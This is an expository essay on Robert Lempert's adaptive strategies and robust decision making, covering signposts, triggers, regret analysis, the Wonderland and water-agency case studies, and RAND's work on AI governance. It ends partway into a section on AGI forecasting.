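# Robert Lempert's adaptive strategies with signposts, applied to emerging technologies and AI governance

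## The parts of an adaptive strategy

An adaptive strategy is a plan that starts with set actions and changes them in specified ways as new information arrives. Prudent people have long planned this way. Since the 1990s, Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research institution, have worked on turning this habit into a method that governments can use and critics can check. They developed it on problems such as climate change, water supply and military planning, where leaders have to act long before they can know the results. People who write rules for artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty, because they must decide now about systems whose abilities and uses nobody can foresee with much confidence.

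Lempert is a principal researcher at RAND and a professor at its graduate school. His biography in Marchau, Walker and colleagues' open-access handbook, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), also lists him as director of RAND's Pardee Center and first president of the field's professional society. The center began in 2001 with a gift from Frederick S. Pardee. Its staff develop methods for weighing the long-range effects of policy, look for issues with consequences 35 to 200 years ahead, and try to use both to inform today's decisions.

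### Deep uncertainty and the trouble with prediction

Most planning handles uncertainty by quantifying it. An insurer cannot say which houses will burn next year, but it can set a premium because it can estimate how many will. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) address situations where this approach fails. They call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, which model describes the system, what probabilities to attach to its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. They took the word "deep" from a 2001 talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow on the position of climate policymakers, but wrote the definition themselves. RAND now uses a shorter wording that covers actions, consequences and probabilities but omits values. Under either wording, disagreement is enough, so two ministries that are each confident in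 their own model face deep uncertainty together if the models conflict.

Experts usually forecast what will probably happen and then recommend the best policy for that future. Lempert and colleagues see two ways this can fail when uncertainty is deep. First, the analysis can stall before it starts because the people who must decide together cannot agree on assumptions. Each of them knows which assumptions favour which policies and will pick probabilities that support the policy they prefer. Second, if they do agree, they tend to end up with a policy designed for one expected future, and that policy may do badly in another.

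Long-range forecasts have often been wrong. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer led a panel of experts through Delphi, a RAND procedure in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Lempert and colleagues review eight of the panel's projections for the year 2000, seven of which did not come about as the panel had pictured them. Marchau and colleagues recount that forecasters for the Channel Tunnel mostly left out low-cost airlines and price competition from the ferries. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it still carried fewer passengers than predicted.

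Bad forecasts alone prove little, though, because forecasters also get things right. In his 2019 chapter, Lempert grants that good predictions are valuable where they exist. His complaint is as much political as statistical. If the case for a policy rests on a forecast, opponents can attack the forecast without discussing the policy, even when the policy would still be sound if the forecast were wrong.

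Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, extends the argument to society at large. The Great Acceleration is the past seventy-five years of unprecedented growth in human activity and in its effects on the planet. He thinks some kind of societal transformation is now inevitable and will surprise experts and decision-makers alike. Experts who keep offering predictions under such conditions can lose people's trust and hinder good decisions. Lempert (2025), in *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, calls it a paradox that society needs experts more than ever, because unaided intuition will fail, just when expert advice has become harder to give. The case for adaptive strategies requires only the weaker premise that nobody can rule such surprises out.

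Lempert wants people to manage uncertainty through their choice of action and to stop counting on science to remove it first, as he explains for climate policy in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025).

### From near-term action to reassessment

Lempert and colleagues illustrate an adaptive strategy with a firm that tries a new product in a test market. If the product sells well, the firm expands distribution; otherwise, it cancels or revises the product. The test launch is the near-term action, sales are the signpost, and expanding, cancelling or revising are the contingent actions. The trigger would be a specific sales figure, which their example does not give. A real firm would need to set one in advance, or its managers will argue afterwards about whether the product sold well.

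For policy, Lempert and colleagues describe an adaptive strategy as an algorithm consisting of an initial set of actions, one or more trends to monitor, and rules for taking new actions based on the trends observed. The terms for these parts come from several people.

Lempert's whole account depends on the idea of *near-term action*, which means what people do now, before the uncertainty is resolved. Lempert and colleagues define long-term policy analysis as the choice among near-term actions that shape the options of later generations. In their view, a good strategy closes some of those options on purpose. For example, parents give their children wide freedom to pursue their own interests but less freedom to abandon the family's values, and democratic constitutions let voters change almost anything except the rule that election results count.

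*Shaping actions*, *hedging actions* and *signposts* come from James Dewar, a RAND colleague who directed the Pardee Center when the 2003 book came out. They are part of Assumption-Based Planning, a method he and others first developed to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. Planners list the written plan's load-bearing assumptions, meaning those whose failure would make the plan fail, and ask which could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime. For each vulnerable assumption, they look for a shaping action that makes its failure less likely, a hedging action that limits the damage if it fails, and a signpost that warns it may be failing.

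Warren Walker, Vincent Marchau and Jan Kwakkel, policy researchers in the Netherlands, built on Dewar's scheme in a method they call dynamic adaptive planning. It differs from Lempert's account on when to hedge. In Lempert's chapter, people can take a hedging action once an assumption begins to fail. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel have them hedge at the outset, which they compare to buying car insurance. Their version is safer, because it may be too late to hedge once an assumption begins to fail.

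A *signpost* is an observation, tracked over time, that shows when the mix of actions may need to change. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel use signposts to check whether a plan is meeting its goals today and whether a known weakness is about to stop it from doing so. Their example is a partly fictitious plan for Schiphol, the Amsterdam airport, to keep its market share without adding to the noise for its neighbours. A count of noise complaints helps show whether the plan is working now, while the number of people moving into the noisy area gives earlier warning that it may stop working.

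The term *trigger* comes from dynamic adaptive planning. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel define triggers as the critical signpost levels, or the events, at which people should take a planned action to keep the plan on course. Lempert has no separate term for this in his general description of an adaptive strategy, where he writes of "pre-designated signpost signals". His chapter uses "trigger" only in a passing remark on the water plans of four North Carolina cities.

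His models do contain triggers. In his 2000 climate policy study with David Robalino, a carbon tax rises at a fixed annual rate, though never faster than the estimated social cost of carbon, and returns to its starting level if global growth falls below a threshold. A subsidy for clean technology ends permanently if the technology's market share passes a level that counts as success, or if it has not reached a lower level after a set number of years. Anyone with the market data could tell whether the subsidy should still be running.

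For *contingent action*, the change of course that a trigger sets off, Lempert cites a 2001 article by Walker and two co-authors; elsewhere in the same chapter he writes "contingency actions". Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel divide these by how far they reach. A defensive action protects the plan and leaves it unchanged, a corrective action adjusts it, and a capitalizing action exploits good news. The Schiphol plan has a ladder of them for several signposts. The numbers are only illustrative:

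| Signpost | Trigger | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that KLM, the main carrier, moves elsewhere | 25% | Attract other airlines |
| | 50% | Convert the terminal for passengers who start or end their trip there |
| | 80% or more | Reassess the whole plan |
| Growth in the number of people affected by noise | 2% | Extend the insulation program and explain the plan again |
| | 5% | Limit take-off and landing slots |
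| | 7.5% | Reassess the whole plan |
| Days with crosswinds | More than 50 a year, two years running | Begin to carry out the plan for a new runway |

*Reassessment* is the highest level of response to both KLM's departure and noise. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel count it among the contingent actions, but it deserves separate treatment because planners decide the other responses in advance. When they reassess, they know only that the analysis behind the plan is no longer valid and that they must plan again, using everything they learned the first time. This lets them respond to surprises for which nobody wrote a trigger. Lempert and colleagues don't use the term, but they also design near-term strategies expecting later decision-makers to revisit them.

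### How early a trigger must come

A trigger marks the start of a response, so it has to sit ahead of the danger by as long as the response takes. Take an invented example. A regulator tracks some hazardous ability of a new technology and gets a reading every six months. After a bad reading the regulator needs two months to decide what to do, and companies then need four months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case the technology crosses the line the day after a reading, and nobody notices for six months. Six, two and four make twelve. The trigger therefore has to be a level that the technology reaches at least twelve months before it becomes dangerous. In general:

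lead time ≥ interval between readings + time to decide + time to act

A regulator who allowed only for the four months of work on safeguards could be eight months late.

To convert those twelve months of lead time into a trigger level, the regulator has to guess how fast the score will rise. Suppose, in the same invented case, that the danger begins at a score of 100. If the score climbs by 3 points a month, the trigger belongs at 64. If it doubles every six months, the trigger belongs at 25, and if it doubles every four months, at 12.5. Under deep uncertainty nobody knows which of these rates is right, so the trigger depends on a small forecast even though the method is meant to do without forecasts. The regulator can set the trigger low and accept more false alarms, or shorten the lead time so that less depends on the guess. For example, taking readings every three months would cut the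 lead time from twelve months to nine.

Preparation also shortens the response time. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel want the studies, engineering designs, and political and financial plans for each contingent action ready before anyone needs them. At Schiphol, that means completing the plans for a sixth runway without building it. Even so, the crosswind trigger in their table looks slow, because two full years of bad wind must pass before construction can start, and the airport loses almost half its hourly capacity in a southwesterly wind. The handbook's glossary adds to the risk of acting too late, because its entry for "trigger point" refers the reader to "adaptation tipping point", the point at which a policy can no longer achieve its objectives. Unless a response takes effect immediately, it has to start before that point.

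### Adaptivity as an excuse for delay

Officials can say "We will monitor the situation and act when necessary" with no intention of acting. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that leaders can feign adaptivity in this way to put off a hard choice, hoping that time will solve the problem or that someone else will have to deal with it. They also acknowledge that rigidity sometimes works better than adaptivity. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling's account of the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other on a narrow road and the one who swerves second wins. A driver who visibly cannot swerve has an advantage over one who remains open to changing course as new information arrives. Analysis, they suggest, should help identify the cases in which an inflexible strategy is more robust.

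They reply that long-term problems generally require adaptation anyway. People in the future will make their own decisions, which will determine whether today's strategy succeeds, so a plan that ignores those decisions leaves out part of the problem.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants a fixed plan for fifty years. It is a weaker answer to the charge of delay, because it shows that later leaders will adapt, not that today's leaders are doing their share. The parts of the strategy offer a better defence, because a strategy with no near-term action, or with signposts but no triggers, is easy to recognise as feigned. Lempert and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss environmental-impact assessments. They observe that an agreement to study a building project before going ahead wins the most support when all sides believe the findings will decide whether it is built.

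That belief is hard to create. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel list two weaknesses of their approach: politicians may resist committing in advance to later actions, and monitoring can be complicated and, over a long period, expensive. If no trigger is ever reached, the adaptive plan may also have cost more than a fixed one. Lempert's carbon-tax study had rules for every change in the tax and the subsidy, but he notes in his chapter that it did not examine how one legislature could make sure the next would follow them.

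## How a strategy is tested on thousands of futures

Triggers and contingent actions can fail in conditions that their designers didn't consider. Lempert and colleagues use computers to look for those conditions before anyone adopts the strategy. Their method, robust decision making (RDM), aims to find a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures.

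### The cycle of testing and redesign

To set up a test, Lempert and colleagues sort what they know into four groups: the actions open to decision-makers, the uncertainties outside their control, the relationships between actions and results, and the measures by which different people would judge those results. A computer model contains the relationships. Each combination of values for the uncertainties is one future, and each run of the model plays out one strategy in one future. The analysts then work through a cycle:

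1. They list candidate strategies, often starting with a plan that someone has already proposed.
2. They run each strategy through the model in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They compute how much worse each strategy does in each future than the best one available there.
4. They search for breaking scenarios, which are plausible futures where the leading strategy does badly by that standard.
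5. They redesign the strategy to cope with those futures, or add a new one, and return to step 2.

Analysts repeat the cycle until they run out of time, money or ideas, and then describe the futures in which their best strategy still fails.

Lempert and colleagues want a model that, unlike a forecasting model, produces as many different plausible futures as possible. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters, because people can strike out an absurd future when they see it but cannot examine one that the model never produced. Lempert (2016) describes a river-management study in which analysts used the client's own water model to test strategies over 24,000 futures, with 26 measures of performance.

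The quantity in step 3 is *regret*. For strategy j in future f, judged by measure m:

Regret_m(j, f) = max over j′ of [Performance_m(j′, f)] − Performance_m(j, f)

The symbol j′ stands for each strategy in the comparison in turn. To calculate a strategy's regret in a given future, analysts subtract its score from the best score any strategy achieves in that future, so the best strategy has a regret of zero. Sometimes they divide regret by the best score to get relative regret. A shortfall of $100 is a relative regret of 50 percent when the best strategy earns $200, and 0.01 percent when it earns $1,000,000.

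The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Lempert and colleagues also measure regret, but they do not use Savage's rule because a single unlikely and terrible future can determine which strategy it selects. They look for a strategy with small regret across many futures and many measures, and then examine the cases where its regret is large.

### Sixteen fixed plans and two adaptive ones

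In a full demonstration in their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues asked which near-term policies would help secure both economic growth and a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South. Economic growth adds to pollution, while innovation lowers the pollution from each unit of output at a speed they call the decoupling rate. If pollution passes a threshold that nobody can observe in advance, the environment starts to lose its capacity to support people. Later decision-makers then choose their own response, and their values and abilities are also uncertain in the model.

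The book has four measures of success. Each covers either the North alone or the whole world, and counts either just income and length of life or environmental quality as well.

The first candidates were sixteen fixed plans, which raised the decoupling rate in the North and the South by different combinations of 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points, and none was robust. Slight Speed-Up, which added one point in both regions, had little regret across a grid of 121 futures when Lempert and colleagues counted only income and length of life in the North. When they counted the whole world and its environment, its regret became overwhelming in futures where growth outran decoupling. Crash Effort, which added two points in the North and four in the South, did well in those futures but imposed needless costs in futures where most of the problem would have gone away without it.

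Slight Speed-Up had nevertheless done well in three futures modelled on the Global Scenario Group's published scenarios, which range from a continuation of present trends to social collapse. A planner who tested it only on those three would have approved it, but it failed in a slightly different version of the collapse scenario.

Lempert and colleagues therefore turned to plans that set a target and let policymakers adjust their effort each year to meet it. They describe one plan, *No Increase*, as holding emissions per unit of GDP constant after 2010, but their definition in the model is stricter because it requires decoupling to keep pace with economic growth. The plan looked robust on the first grid. They then ran a computer search from 500 random futures, moving from each toward higher regret, and threw out results with implausible populations. In the worst remaining future, cutting pollution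 in the South cost about ten times what it had historically. The South's economy collapsed under the target, although the environment in that future could have absorbed nearly ten times today's pollution.

*Safety Valve* has the same target, but policymakers relax it if the yearly cost passes 1 percent of GDP in either region. In an adaptive strategy's terms, cost is the signpost and 1 percent is the trigger. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) later used a safety valve of this kind as its example of a policy designed to change with circumstances. In the worst case for *Safety Valve*, pollution controls are again expensive, so policymakers relax the target and the economy keeps growing, but people in this future are extremely sensitive to environmental damage and waves of epidemics kill many of them.

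The scores below are for the whole world with the environment included, in percent:

| Strategy | Score in its worst case | Best available strategy there | Best score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Increase | −7 | A strict target in the North, none in the South | 6 | 13 |
| Safety Valve | −10 | Looser targets that nobody may relax | −2 | 8 |

Safety Valve's worst case has a smaller regret than No Increase's but a worse outcome. Another plan would have produced a good result in No Increase's worst case, whereas even the best plan on the list led to a dismal century in Safety Valve's. Lempert and colleagues suggest that public-health or education policies might have helped, but the Wonderland model cannot represent them. They also call the scenario perverse because the South's later leaders in it care nothing about human health. People using the method for a real decision could reject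 such a future or change how the model represents those leaders, though the book warns that perverse things do occasionally happen.

These worst cases are only the worst that one kind of search found. In a separate sample of 5,000 futures, Safety Valve had lower regret than the strict-target plans in most of them, but No Increase had the lowest maximum regret of all the strategies compared. The searches had found a higher maximum regret for No Increase (13) than for Safety Valve (8), so a ranking by maximum regret alone could favor either plan, depending on which futures were examined. No Increase also had higher regret than doing nothing over much of the 5,000-future sample.

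### What someone would have to believe to reject Safety Valve

Since Safety Valve could still fail, Lempert and colleagues asked how likely failure would have to be before policymakers should choose another strategy. They drew a sample spread evenly over the uncertainties and kept 2,278 futures with plausible populations. Safety Valve had regret above 2 percent in 51 of them. Among the alternatives, a plan called M12 had the lowest average regret in those 51 futures. Its targets are looser than Safety Valve's, but policymakers enforce them regardless of cost.

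Let φ be the odds of a failing future relative to any other. When φ is 1, all 2,278 futures are equally likely; when φ is 10, each failing future is ten times as likely as each of the rest. The expected regret of strategy j is then:

E_j = (2,227 × E_j,S + φ × 51 × E_j,F) ÷ (2,227 + φ × 51)

E_j,S is the strategy's average regret in the 2,227 futures where Safety Valve succeeds, and E_j,F is its average regret in the 51 where Safety Valve fails. As φ rises, the failures count more. Safety Valve has lower expected regret than M12 until φ reaches nearly 10, and above that M12 is the better choice.

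A factor of ten is a less demanding standard than it sounds, because few of the futures are failures. At φ = 10, the failing futures count as 510 out of a weighted total of 2,737, or about 19 percent of the probability. So policymakers should drop Safety Valve if they think there is roughly a one-in-five chance of a future in which it fails. The percentage is also a steadier guide than the factor. If the analysts had sampled twice as many harmless futures of the same kind, the factor would have doubled to about 20, but the percentage would have stayed the same.

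Lempert and colleagues asked a group of RAND experts to try to defeat Safety Valve with surprises the team had missed. The experts proposed a global epidemic, a generation that lives in a virtual world and cares nothing for what people value today, and a technological advance that doubles the decoupling rate. When the analysts allowed for the advance, Safety Valve failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, and a plan with still looser targets became the best alternative. The factor fell to about 5, so the failing futures need to hold only about 12 percent of the probability (305 out of 2,508).

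Lempert and colleagues conclude that the surprises do not significantly challenge Safety Valve, though they grant that the experts could probably have made it fail with more time or a more flexible model. The drop from 19 to 12 percent seems more serious than they conclude, because someone who put the chance of failure at 15 percent would keep Safety Valve under the first calculation and abandon it under the second.

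### Finding what the failing futures have in common

Nobody can judge the likelihood of 51 separate futures, each with some forty settings, so people need a short description of what makes the strategy fail. Lempert, Groves, Popper and colleagues (2006), in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, made producing one a regular step of RDM. After finding a promising strategy, they identify clusters of futures to which it is vulnerable and weigh the trade-offs in hedging against each cluster. They demonstrated the method on pollution control over the twenty-first century, the subject of the 2003 book, and showed that people can read the clusters as narrative scenarios.

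Analysts now call this step scenario discovery. One algorithm used for it, PRIM, detects combinations of uncertainties that make a strategy perform poorly (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018). PRIM starts with a box that contains every future in the sample. It repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the futures left inside. The analyst chooses where to stop. Further trimming removes successes from the box but can also remove failures, so a small box may contain almost nothing but failures and still miss most of them. The sides of the final box can be stated as plain conditions, such as rainfall below a certain level.

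Planners have traditionally picked a few scenarios by discussion, so they can be accused of picking the ones that suited them. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, instead used statistics on many model runs to find the scenarios that mattered most to water planning in California.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) gives a local example of such a scenario, from RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 futures. In nearly 120 of them, it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency had expected, counting the cost of shortages. Three of six uncertainties together explained the high costs: rainfall at least 10 percent lower, a drop of at least 3 percent in the share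 of rain reaching the aquifers, and larger than expected effects of climate change on imported water. If any one of the three was missing, the plan should have done reasonably well. Managers can discuss and monitor these three conditions, which they could hardly do with 120 separate runs.

### Objections to the method

The results depend on the Wonderland model, which has no schools and lumps China, India and Nigeria together in its "South", so they don't justify adopting Safety Valve as climate policy. Lempert and colleagues say the study falls short of policy relevance because the model lacks detail and no real stakeholders took part.

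A more detailed model would not necessarily be better for this purpose. Lempert and his colleagues considered International Futures, a respected model that covers 162 countries, but rejected it because its equations assume that markets keep working throughout the century. It could not produce a breakdown of institutions, so it could not test whether a policy would prevent one. Their general remedy is to run several models, or one with competing sets of equations, and to add any plausible future that a participant proposes. This still leaves out any possibility that nobody thinks of, however many runs the analysts make.

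The results also depend on which strategies analysts compare. Mogensen and Thorstad, two philosophers at Oxford, object in *Tough enough?* (2022) that adding an option can turn a winner into a loser under a regret measure, even though nothing about the winner has changed. In its worst case, Safety Valve has a regret of 8 because another plan scored −2. If the analysts had never thought of that plan and the next-best one had scored −9, Safety Valve's regret would have been 1, below the 2 percent line for failure, with exactly the same epidemics. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard of acceptable performance instead, especially for global catastrophes. They point out that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if people discovered that it was too late to avoid it.

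The 2003 book defends regret as a measure because decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives. That is a real concern for officials, but low regret is little help to people living through a disaster that every available plan would have allowed. RDM can use either regret or a fixed limit. The California water agency set a cost limit, and RAND counted the futures in which the plan exceeded it.

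Mogensen and Thorstad's other main objection concerns probability. RDM is supposed to spare people from agreeing on odds, but saying that a strategy does well across a "wide range" of futures requires some way to measure the range. Counting the futures in a sample gives each the same weight, which is mathematically the same as treating them as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad see a possible answer when analysts test a strategy against many probability estimates, since none of the estimates has to be correct. They find the objection harder to answer when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

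Lempert and colleagues bring in probability at the last step, when analysts have reduced a long list of uncertainties to a few bets, and ask what odds would change the choice. They regard this as consistent with standard probabilistic decision theory but in the reverse order. This works well for the final choice, because policymakers can see the bet and refuse it, but the earlier steps still weight futures equally. M12 became the rival to Safety Valve because it had the lowest average regret over 51 failing futures that the analysts treated as equally likely. Someone who thought a few of those futures were much more likely than the others might have picked a different rival and found a different tipping point. The book notes that analysts can repeat the calculation with other probabilities, and a careful user should do so.

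### Evidence from real decisions

Sound logic alone would not show that RDM leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that, according to the 2006 paper, only empirical tests can settle whether the method helps people decide better than traditional approaches do.

The clearest numbers come from the water agency. RAND kept the near-term actions of the 2005 plan and added a check every five years on the gap between projected supply and demand, with corrective action if the gap grew past a set threshold. The check and corrective action alone cut the number of high-cost futures from nearly 120 to about 30 out of 200. The agency chose to add more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which lowered the number to 25. A fixed plan with every improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures, but it was the hardest to carry out. In the model, monitoring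 was a cheap substitute for much of the early investment. The figures count simulated futures and depend on the agency taking corrective action when it is due.

RAND's other main example is terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks, and in 2007 it debated whether to continue. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the program would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied that assumption from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses, along with sixteen other parameters, and found that the program saved taxpayers money over most of the range. The official estimates therefore depended on one doubtful assumption. Congress renewed the program. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly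 to the debate, which is plausible, but Congress might have renewed the program anyway.

Both accounts come from the people who did the work, and neither includes a comparison with similar decision-makers who planned in the usual way. Mogensen and Thorstad add that RDM is too new for anyone to have observed its long-run results. The studies Lempert cites in its favour deal with how people use and perceive the tools today. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a philosophical defence of methods like RDM, points out that traditional methods also have a mixed record on such problems. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the failures of older methods are no reason to prefer RDM to other new methods.

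In some fields, the wait can be shorter than a century. RAND's simulations for the water agency run to 2030, when anyone will be able to compare the agency's costs with the limit it set. But that comparison will cover only one future, and a weak plan can succeed if rainfall is favorable. A fair test would follow many agencies, some using RDM and some not, through different weather.

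## What Lempert and RAND have proposed for new technologies and AI

Lempert's most complete adaptive strategy for a new technology concerns clean energy. In 2000 he and David Robalino asked whether a government that wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions needs only a carbon tax or should also subsidize low-carbon technology. Standard economics favors the tax. Subsidies are popular with politicians but have a mixed record. They matter most if firms put off using a new technology because each is waiting for others to try it. In 2025 Lempert was still using the study to demonstrate RDM.

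### Taxes and subsidies for clean technology

Lempert and Robalino compared four policies: no action, a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together. In their model, many producers each chose repeatedly among energy sources with high, medium or low emissions. The producers did not know exactly how well a new technology worked. They learned by using it or by asking others who had, and its cost could fall as more of them adopted it. A good technology could therefore stall if too few producers tried it early.

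The model had thirty uncertain inputs. Lempert and Robalino kept only combinations that reproduced economic growth and energy market shares from 1950 to 2000, and used a search algorithm to find as varied a set of these as possible. The 1,611 resulting futures all matched the same past, but their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

The signposts for changing the tax and the subsidy were economic growth, the estimated social cost of carbon and the market share of the subsidized technology.

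The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two policies. The tax alone did better than the combination only where new technology spread easily, climate damage was small, or both. Even there, adding the subsidy did little harm, and leaving it out could do more harm in other futures. So a government that doesn't know which kind of future it faces has good reason to use both. Lempert and Robalino then had a computer search the inputs they had not yet examined for a plausible future that would overturn this result. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

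The study makes a better case for the mix of policies than for the triggers. Lempert and Robalino chose the trigger levels that gave the highest economic output in one average future, although they report that this simplification made little difference to the results. They also made every tax and subsidy in the comparison adaptive, so the study has no fixed tax to compare against and doesn't show how much the triggers contributed.

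Government agencies can collect market shares and growth rates fairly easily. Deciding what they should measure for AI is harder. Lempert's work on AI has mostly dealt with what a good future with AI would look like and how people could get there, rather than with this measurement problem.

### Lempert's work on AI

In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (2019), Parson, Lempert and colleagues ask whether AI could spread power and wealth more evenly instead of concentrating them. The paper grew out of two days of discussion, and they describe its ideas as speculative.

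Parson and colleagues suggest that AI systems use robust decision making (RDM). Most automated systems choose whatever scores highest on a single measure. A system using RDM would instead look for actions that do acceptably well under many assumptions, including different assumptions about what people value. Parson and colleagues hope that such systems would treat people with conflicting values more fairly, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet used RDM in AI.

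People would also monitor these systems and adjust them over time. If an AI system did some of a government agency's work, for example, citizens would set its priorities, observe the results and change those priorities if they wanted a different balance. This resembles the feedback in an adaptive strategy, but Parson and colleagues don't specify which results citizens should track or how bad the results must be before anyone steps in.

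Their most definite plan for a change of course is for a business run by AI. The business would compete as hard as it could at first, under a binding commitment to behave differently later, perhaps by licensing its inventions for free after an initial period. A date triggers the change, so the business would change course on schedule whatever happened in the meantime.

Parson and colleagues also discuss a problem with waiting for signposts. David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology, argued that people cannot control a technology well early on because they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, powerful interests depend on it and resist control. Parson and colleagues consider this a persistent tension but don't think it makes control impossible. The time a regulator needs to act can therefore grow during the wait. A trigger that leaves enough time when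 officials write it may leave too little five years later, when the industry has more lawyers and customers.

Lempert returned to hopeful futures in a workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on June 12, 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop. The twelve participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress. Most already had some connection to one of the hosts.

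The workshop used *backcasting*, a method that John Robinson and his colleagues pioneered for energy and environmental planning. People imagine themselves in a future they would like and work backward to the steps that could have led there, whereas forecasters start from the present and ask what will probably happen. Backcasting leaves fewer paths to consider because the destination is fixed, and people are less likely to assume the future will resemble the present. It also encourages them to think about what they can do, which a forecast of the most likely future may not.

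Lempert and colleagues gave two groups different descriptions of 2045. In one, called Rising Choir, robots do more than 95 percent of daily tasks, the world economy is twenty times larger, and billions of people take part directly in public decisions through an open-source AI tool. In the other, The Singularis, people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony, and everyone works about ten hours a week. Participants pretended to have written a best-selling book in 2045 about how their world came about. They had to explain which actions between 2025 and 2030 mattered, what followed, and which surprises helped or got in the way. A journalist then interviewed a speaker from each group as if the book existed.

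Staff from the Long Run Institute presented three cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: machines that displaced workers, the investment booms and crashes that came with technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies that dominated many industries. The groups then revised their accounts.

In the morning, participants mostly challenged the scenarios. The Rising Choir group doubted that AI would expand the economy twentyfold, because earlier technologies had not always raised productivity. In the afternoon, the same group discussed how institutions built in the twentieth century might have to change. By the end of the day, participants called for more flexible regulation and international cooperation. They worried that a few companies would control essential AI services and that governments lacked the expertise to regulate them.

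Lempert and colleagues conclude that the historical cases appeared to broaden the discussion. Next time, they would supply more detail and data, invite a wider range of people, and let participants write their own scenarios. They would also test whether the historical cases make a difference, for example by running some workshops without them. Such a test is needed because both groups heard the cases after a morning of discussion and might have moved on from criticizing the scenarios anyway.

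Neither the 2019 paper nor the workshop produced signposts or triggers for AI policy. The workshop came close by having participants imagine surprises that might prevent a good future. Each surprise could have led to a signpost if the groups had also asked what would give early warning of it and how people should respond. Lempert and colleagues also chose to leave existential risk out of the workshop, which suited an exercise about what people want from AI but excluded the disasters for which an early trigger would matter most. RDM could help supply the missing signposts and triggers by treating one of the groups' pathways as a strategy and searching for futures in which it fails.

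Lempert's two essays from 2025 are more general. In his essay on the Great Acceleration, he recommends that experts use several competing models, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with decision-makers and the public. In his essay on expert advice, he includes disruptive new technologies among the products of seven decades of growth and asks experts to help find policies that will turn out well whatever happens. None of the strategies in his Wonderland study met that standard. Judging by RAND's summaries, he doesn't propose signposts or triggers for AI in either essay.

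### RAND's strategies for the transition to advanced AI

Other RAND researchers have written more directly about what governments should do, in papers that Lempert did not co-author.

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) argues that the United States has paid too little attention to a comprehensive strategy for AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has short- and medium-term steps for keeping the country's lead in AI, but Mazarr and Agachi want a strategy for the wider economic and geopolitical transition. They think the transition's effects may take longer to appear than some enthusiasts claim. They describe six archetypal strategies and identify several "no-regret steps" that could serve as a foundation.

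A no-regret step is normally one worth taking in any future, so it makes a good near-term action, and officials who disagree about the long-term strategy may still agree on it. By Lempert's measure, however, a step that is useful in every future can still involve regret if the same money would have done more good elsewhere. RAND's summary of the paper has no signposts or triggers to help officials choose among the six strategies as events unfold.

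In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about a race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of work. If governments believe the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they may race in ways that endanger everyone's security, including their own. Drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military power. Their strategy does not try to win the race or restrict progress toward AGI.

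In James Dewar's terms, the ability to counter rivals is mainly a shaping action, because it makes aggression less likely, and resilience is mainly a hedge. In a later paper, RAND researchers argue that resilience may do little more than protect profits and market positions if AI turns out well, but could determine whether organizations or even nations survive if AI incidents spread through infrastructure and supply chains.

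Frelinger and Mueller also want to leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible, which is useful only if leaders can tell when to use one. As RAND summarizes it, the strategy covers what to build now but has no signposts, triggers or contingent actions for later.

### Triggers for rethinking AGI timelines

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, go further and suggest triggers. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They recommend adaptive planning because they don't think forecasts of AGI are reliable enough to plan around. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. The median date for the full automation of labor in the same survey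 was 2116. Rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

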